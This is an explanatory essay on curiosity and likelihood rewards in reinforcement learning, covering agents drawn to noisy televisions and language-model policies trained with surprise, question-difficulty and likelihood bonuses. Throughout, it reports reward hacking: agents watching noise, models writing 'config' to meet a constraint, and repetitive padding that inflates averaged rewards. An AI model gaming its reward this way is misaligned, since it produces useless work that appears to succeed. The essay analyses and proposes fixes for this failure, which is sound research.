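The assumption often holds. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with the surprisal of the next observation, −log p, as their only reward. In the best version, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, for example, seeking surprise kept the agent alive, because a long rally leaves a complicated pattern of bricks that the agent can't yet predict, while losing the game returns it to a familiar starting screen.

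A reward for prediction error fails if the environment contains something unpredictable. The standard example is a television showing random images. The predictor never learns what comes next, so its error stays high, and the agent gets more reward by watching than by exploring. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this as reward hacking, because watching the television maximises the reward but provides no useful information.

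*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a simple environment, a 30-by-30 grid in which the left half is predictable and the right half is pure noise. The agent starts on the boundary. In a blog post of the same name, Bhaskara reports that an agent rewarded for surprise moved into the noisy half within the first few thousand steps and spent none of its late training in the predictable half.

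The agent can also make the noise itself. Burda and colleagues gave agents in a 3D maze control of a television, and concluded that an agent that is the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) tested a similar trap in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. In a simple world of connected rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The trap stopped ordinary curious agents from exploring, and also caught agents that used random network distillation, a popular method that many researchers had thought immune to noise.

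### Uncertainty that learning can remove

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing being predicted. More data or training can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Either kind can cause high prediction error, and a reward for raw error does not distinguish between them.

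Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward the predictor's improvement, called learning progress, instead of its error. Suppose a room contains a painting and a television that shows one of 1,000 pictures at random. Over four visits, the prediction error for the painting falls from 6.91 nats to 3, 1 and 0.2, while the error for the television stays at 6.91. A reward equal to the prediction error totals 11.1 nats for the painting and 27.6 for the television. A reward equal to the drop in error between visits totals 6.7 for the painting and zero for the television. A dark room also gives no reward, because the predictor has nothing left to learn about it.

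Learning progress, like information gain, is a difference between two uncertainties. It compares a predictor's uncertainty before and after training, whereas the rewards for quotations and searches compare the same verifier's uncertainty with and without some context.

Progress is harder to measure than the example suggests, because the agent usually trains its predictor on one observation and then checks the error on that same observation. Training on a random picture makes that picture slightly easier to predict, so even noise can appear to produce some progress. Bhaskara and Wang also point out that a single observation gives a very noisy estimate. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain at a given place once the predictor has finished learning, and subtract this estimate from the current error.

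In the grid, where half the cells were noise, the predictor's final error on the learnable half was 7.11 when the reward was raw surprise and 2.94 when it was the drop in surprise after one training step. The agent with a critic had the lowest error of the methods that weren't told where the noise was. It spent about 70% of its late training in the learnable half, compared with about 95% for an agent that was told the true noise level.

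Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead train the predictor to estimate the variance of the next observation, and subtract that variance from the squared error. They first tried this on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor kept producing much larger rewards for the random pairs. With the variance subtracted, both kinds of pair produced about the same reward.

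### Surprise bonuses for text

If a language model is rewarded only for the surprise of text it writes itself, the highest-scoring text is gibberish. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 have an average surprisal of at least log 150,000, or 11.9 nats, compared with less than 3 nats for typical Wikipedia or web text. If a frozen model does the scoring, the model being trained can score even higher by always writing the token to which the scorer assigns the lowest probability. If the model scores its own text, its expected surprise is its own entropy, which is highest when every token is equally likely.

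Surprise also doesn't wear off when a frozen model scores the text. A curious agent's predictor keeps learning, so frequently visited places become less rewarding, whereas a frozen verifier gives a serial number the same prior uncertainty at the end of training as at the start.

A small bonus for surprise can still be useful. Training on human preferences tends to make a model's answers more alike. To restore some variety, Sun, Chai and colleagues (*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) added a small network that predicts the language model's next internal state from its current state and the token it has just chosen. The bonus for each token is the size of the prediction error.

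Several features of the method limit nonsense:

- A learned reward model still scores the whole response for quality.
- A penalty applies when the policy moves away from the model it started as. With a coefficient of 0.05, one of those they tried, a token that the policy has raised from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.5 costs 0.43 points each time it appears.
- The bonus has a small weight, because its raw values are much larger than the quality score.
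- The small network keeps training, so familiar states earn less over time.

Sun and colleagues also give no bonus when the policy picks its own most probable token, which restricts the bonus to about 20% of tokens. This reduces the total bonus possible but doesn't protect against gibberish, since improbable tokens still qualify. They also subtract the mean bonus. If that mean is taken within a single response, the bonuses in it sum to zero, so writing more can't increase the total.

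On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained in the usual way had a diversity score (the share of its word sequences that were distinct) of 0.213. With the bonus, this rose to 0.284 and the reward model's average score rose from 0.90 to 0.95. The reward model's score matters more, because even random strings would get an excellent diversity score, but the policy was trained on that same reward model. In a separate, reassuring check, GPT-4 graded answers to a general set of questions, and all four models that Sun and colleagues tested scored higher with the bonus than without it, by 0.10 to 0.47 points on a ten-point scale.

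In the same study, extending the bonus from about 20% of tokens to all of them left diversity about the same but lowered the reward model's score from 0.95 to 0.88. This is evidence that too much reward for surprise lowers quality, although the loss was modest and the result doesn't show that the model began to write obscure text.

### Questions that divide the solver

A model can also earn a reward for making a solver uncertain. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) use one model both to write questions and to solve them, with no human-written examples. The solver attempts each question four times, and the question writer earns 1 point if some but not all of the answers agree. It earns nothing if all four agree, since the question was probably too easy, or if all four differ, since it was probably too hard. For programming problems, it earns the point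 if the solution passes some but not all of the tests.

The upper limit on difficulty filters out pure noise, because a meaningless question should produce four different answers and earn nothing, but it doesn't filter out ambiguous questions. Suppose a question has two equally plausible readings, and each attempt picks one at random. All four attempts agree only one time in eight, so the question earns the point 87.5% of the time. A clear question that the solver gets right 95% of the time earns it less than 19% of the time. An obscure yes-or-no question earns the point as often as an ambiguous one, because a solver that doesn't know the answer has to guess.

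An arithmetic question from Chen and colleagues shows how this might happen. After 20 training steps, the question writer produced 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The division leaves a fraction, and the question doesn't ask for rounding. The solver dropped the fraction and answered 235, though the value is about 235.69. Another attempt might well have kept the decimals, and the disagreement would have earned the question writer a point. Chen and colleagues present this question as an example of healthy progress towards harder problems.

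One question doesn't show a trend, and they didn't count how many questions were ambiguous or obscure. They acknowledge that nothing ensures the questions are reasonable or relevant. They did measure the solver's accuracy on separate tests, which rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations and from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding the question writer. Training only the solver produced accuracies of 93.4%, 56.3% and 34.3%. Rewarding the question writer for dividing the solver therefore seems to have helped a little and did no obvious harm. However, all these figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in 100 training steps, so they wouldn't show whether the questions got worse late in training and reduced the solver's accuracy.

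### Rewarding likelihood

The opposite approach is to reward text for being easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues tried this because the models they were training to follow formatting constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, had learned to satisfy the constraints without answering the question. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, one model wrote only "config". Such a response is an unlikely reply to the request, so a bonus for likelihood should discourage it.

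The bonus was small. It was 0.1 times the exponential of the response's average log-probability per token, which a frozen copy of the original model computed given the request alone. Only responses that satisfied at least one constraint received it. The bonus was about 0.02 points at the original model's average of −1.50 and about 0.05 at the trained model's −0.68, compared with 1 point for satisfying every constraint.

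The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-5.6 Sol graded quality from 1 to 10. The last two rows are explained below.

| Reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
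| Bonus above a lower limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Bonus between two limits | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus raised likelihood, but mostly through repetition. The share of two-token sequences that were distinct within a response fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Responses averaged 1,677 tokens with a limit of 2,048, which suggests that many reached the limit.

Repetition can raise the reward because the reward is based on an average over tokens. A typical response from before training has 485 tokens at 1.50 nats each. Adding 585 tokens of perfectly predictable repetition would lower the average to 0.68 nats without improving the original text. Even a bonus of a few hundredths of a point can shape training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies the bonus whenever all the attempts at a request satisfy the same constraints.

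The reward for constraints alone lowered quality from 3.98 to 2.16, and adding the bonus lowered it further to 1.91. The bonus mainly changed the kind of failure, from answers that were too short to be useful to answers that were long and repetitive.

Yoon and colleagues propose a fix called CALIF, which rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraints and once without. The likelihoods of these two answers, both measured given the request alone, become the lower and upper limits of the range. A response within the range gets the full bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies any constraint. A response below the range gets only its score for the constraints, and one above it gets no reward, even for constraints it satisfies.

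Both limits matter. Without the upper limit, quality was 3.51 and responses were 780 tokens long. Without the lower limit, quality was 2.16 and responses averaged 106 tokens. With both, quality stayed at its original level. But the model trained with both limits satisfied far fewer constraints than the one trained on constraints alone, though some of the latter's successes were responses like "config". Aiming for a range also fits the finding by Meister and colleagues that people tend to prefer text of moderate surprisal.

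### TCER and the pull towards trivial text

Likelihood can also serve as the main reward. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied this for essays, stories and other writing that has no correct answer. They fine-tuned a model on good writing, froze it, and rewarded a policy for the average log-probability the frozen model gave the policy's text.

They prove that a policy maximises the expected reward by always writing the specialist's most probable token. At each point in the text, the expected reward is an average of fixed scores, one per possible token, weighted by how often the policy chooses each. The average is highest when all the weight is on the token with the highest score, which is the specialist's most probable one. They call the resulting drift towards formulaic text "triviality bias", and the policy's entropy did fall steadily in training.

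The drift did less damage than the theory might suggest. When training started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the likelihood reward beat fine-tuning alone on eight of nine writing benchmarks. Training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model and stopped after 1,000 steps, so the policy never came close to the optimum in the proof. The researchers noticed that some responses became more verbose and repetitive in the examples they looked at, but they give no figures for length.

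Their correction, TCER, adds a kind of information gain. It compares the specialist with the general model from which they made it:

reward per token = log p + 3 × (1 − p)² × log(p/q)

Here p is the specialist's probability for the token and q is the general model's. The logarithm of p/q is large for tokens much more typical of good writing than of text in general. The factor (1 − p)² removes the correction for tokens that were almost certain. The probabilities below are invented.

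| Token | p | q | Likelihood reward | TCER reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Typical of good writing | 0.3 | 0.05 | −1.20 | 1.43 |
| Rare, but less so in good writing | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | 8.66 |

The correction reverses the order, so the policy no longer earns the most from the safest token. But it can go too far. In the last row, a token that the specialist would write only one time in a hundred gets by far the highest reward, because the ratio between the two models' probabilities can be largest for rare tokens. Information gain has the same bias towards obscure text, but this reward compares two models instead of two contexts. The method limits the bias by adding a small constant to both probabilities inside the logarithm (included in the figures above), which caps the logarithm at about 11.5.

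The combined reward, TCER, scored higher than the likelihood reward on all nine benchmarks, by about 1.6 points on average. Models graded the answers, so a bias toward longer answers could have affected the scores.

When Wang and colleagues dropped the likelihood term and rewarded only the information-gain correction, the policy scored below the fine-tuned model on all nine benchmarks, including 76.2 against 83.1 on a test of long-form writing. Rewarding the gain alone was thus worse than not training on any reward. A preference for rare tokens would explain this, but the cause is unclear because the researchers report only benchmark scores for this version, not how rare its words were or how long its responses were.

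### Length does not identify the cause

Whether a reward encourages long text depends on how it combines the tokens as well as on whether it favours surprise or predictability.

| | Summed over tokens | Averaged per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for surprise | Longer text: every token adds something | Rarer tokens, at any length |
| Reward for likelihood | Shorter text: every token subtracts something | Longer text, if the additions are repetitive |

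A reward for surprise encourages longer responses when it is summed over tokens, and a reward for likelihood encourages them when it is averaged. Researchers therefore can't tell which incentive is at work just from seeing responses get longer. The usual fix, dividing the reward by length, would remove the incentive in the first case but create it in the second.

Finding repetition helps to rule out a reward for surprise, since repeated text is easy to predict, but it doesn't distinguish between the other possible causes. The unnormalised information-gain reward that Tan and colleagues tested in CTRL-RAG produced repetitive responses that ran to the maximum length, because tiny positive gains added up. Those responses sound similar to the ones Yoon and colleagues got from an averaged likelihood bonus. Averaging stopped the growth in length in the CTRL-RAG experiment, but in Yoon and colleagues'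 experiment it meant that repetition increased the reward.

Finding the cause requires looking at each term of the reward separately to see which ones rose during training. If responses get longer and their prior uncertainty per token rises, the policy is probably getting reward for writing text that is hard to predict. If responses get longer but prior uncertainty per token falls, the policy is probably padding them with predictable text. Recomputing the reward on the same responses with a different divisor would show whether the padding still increases it.
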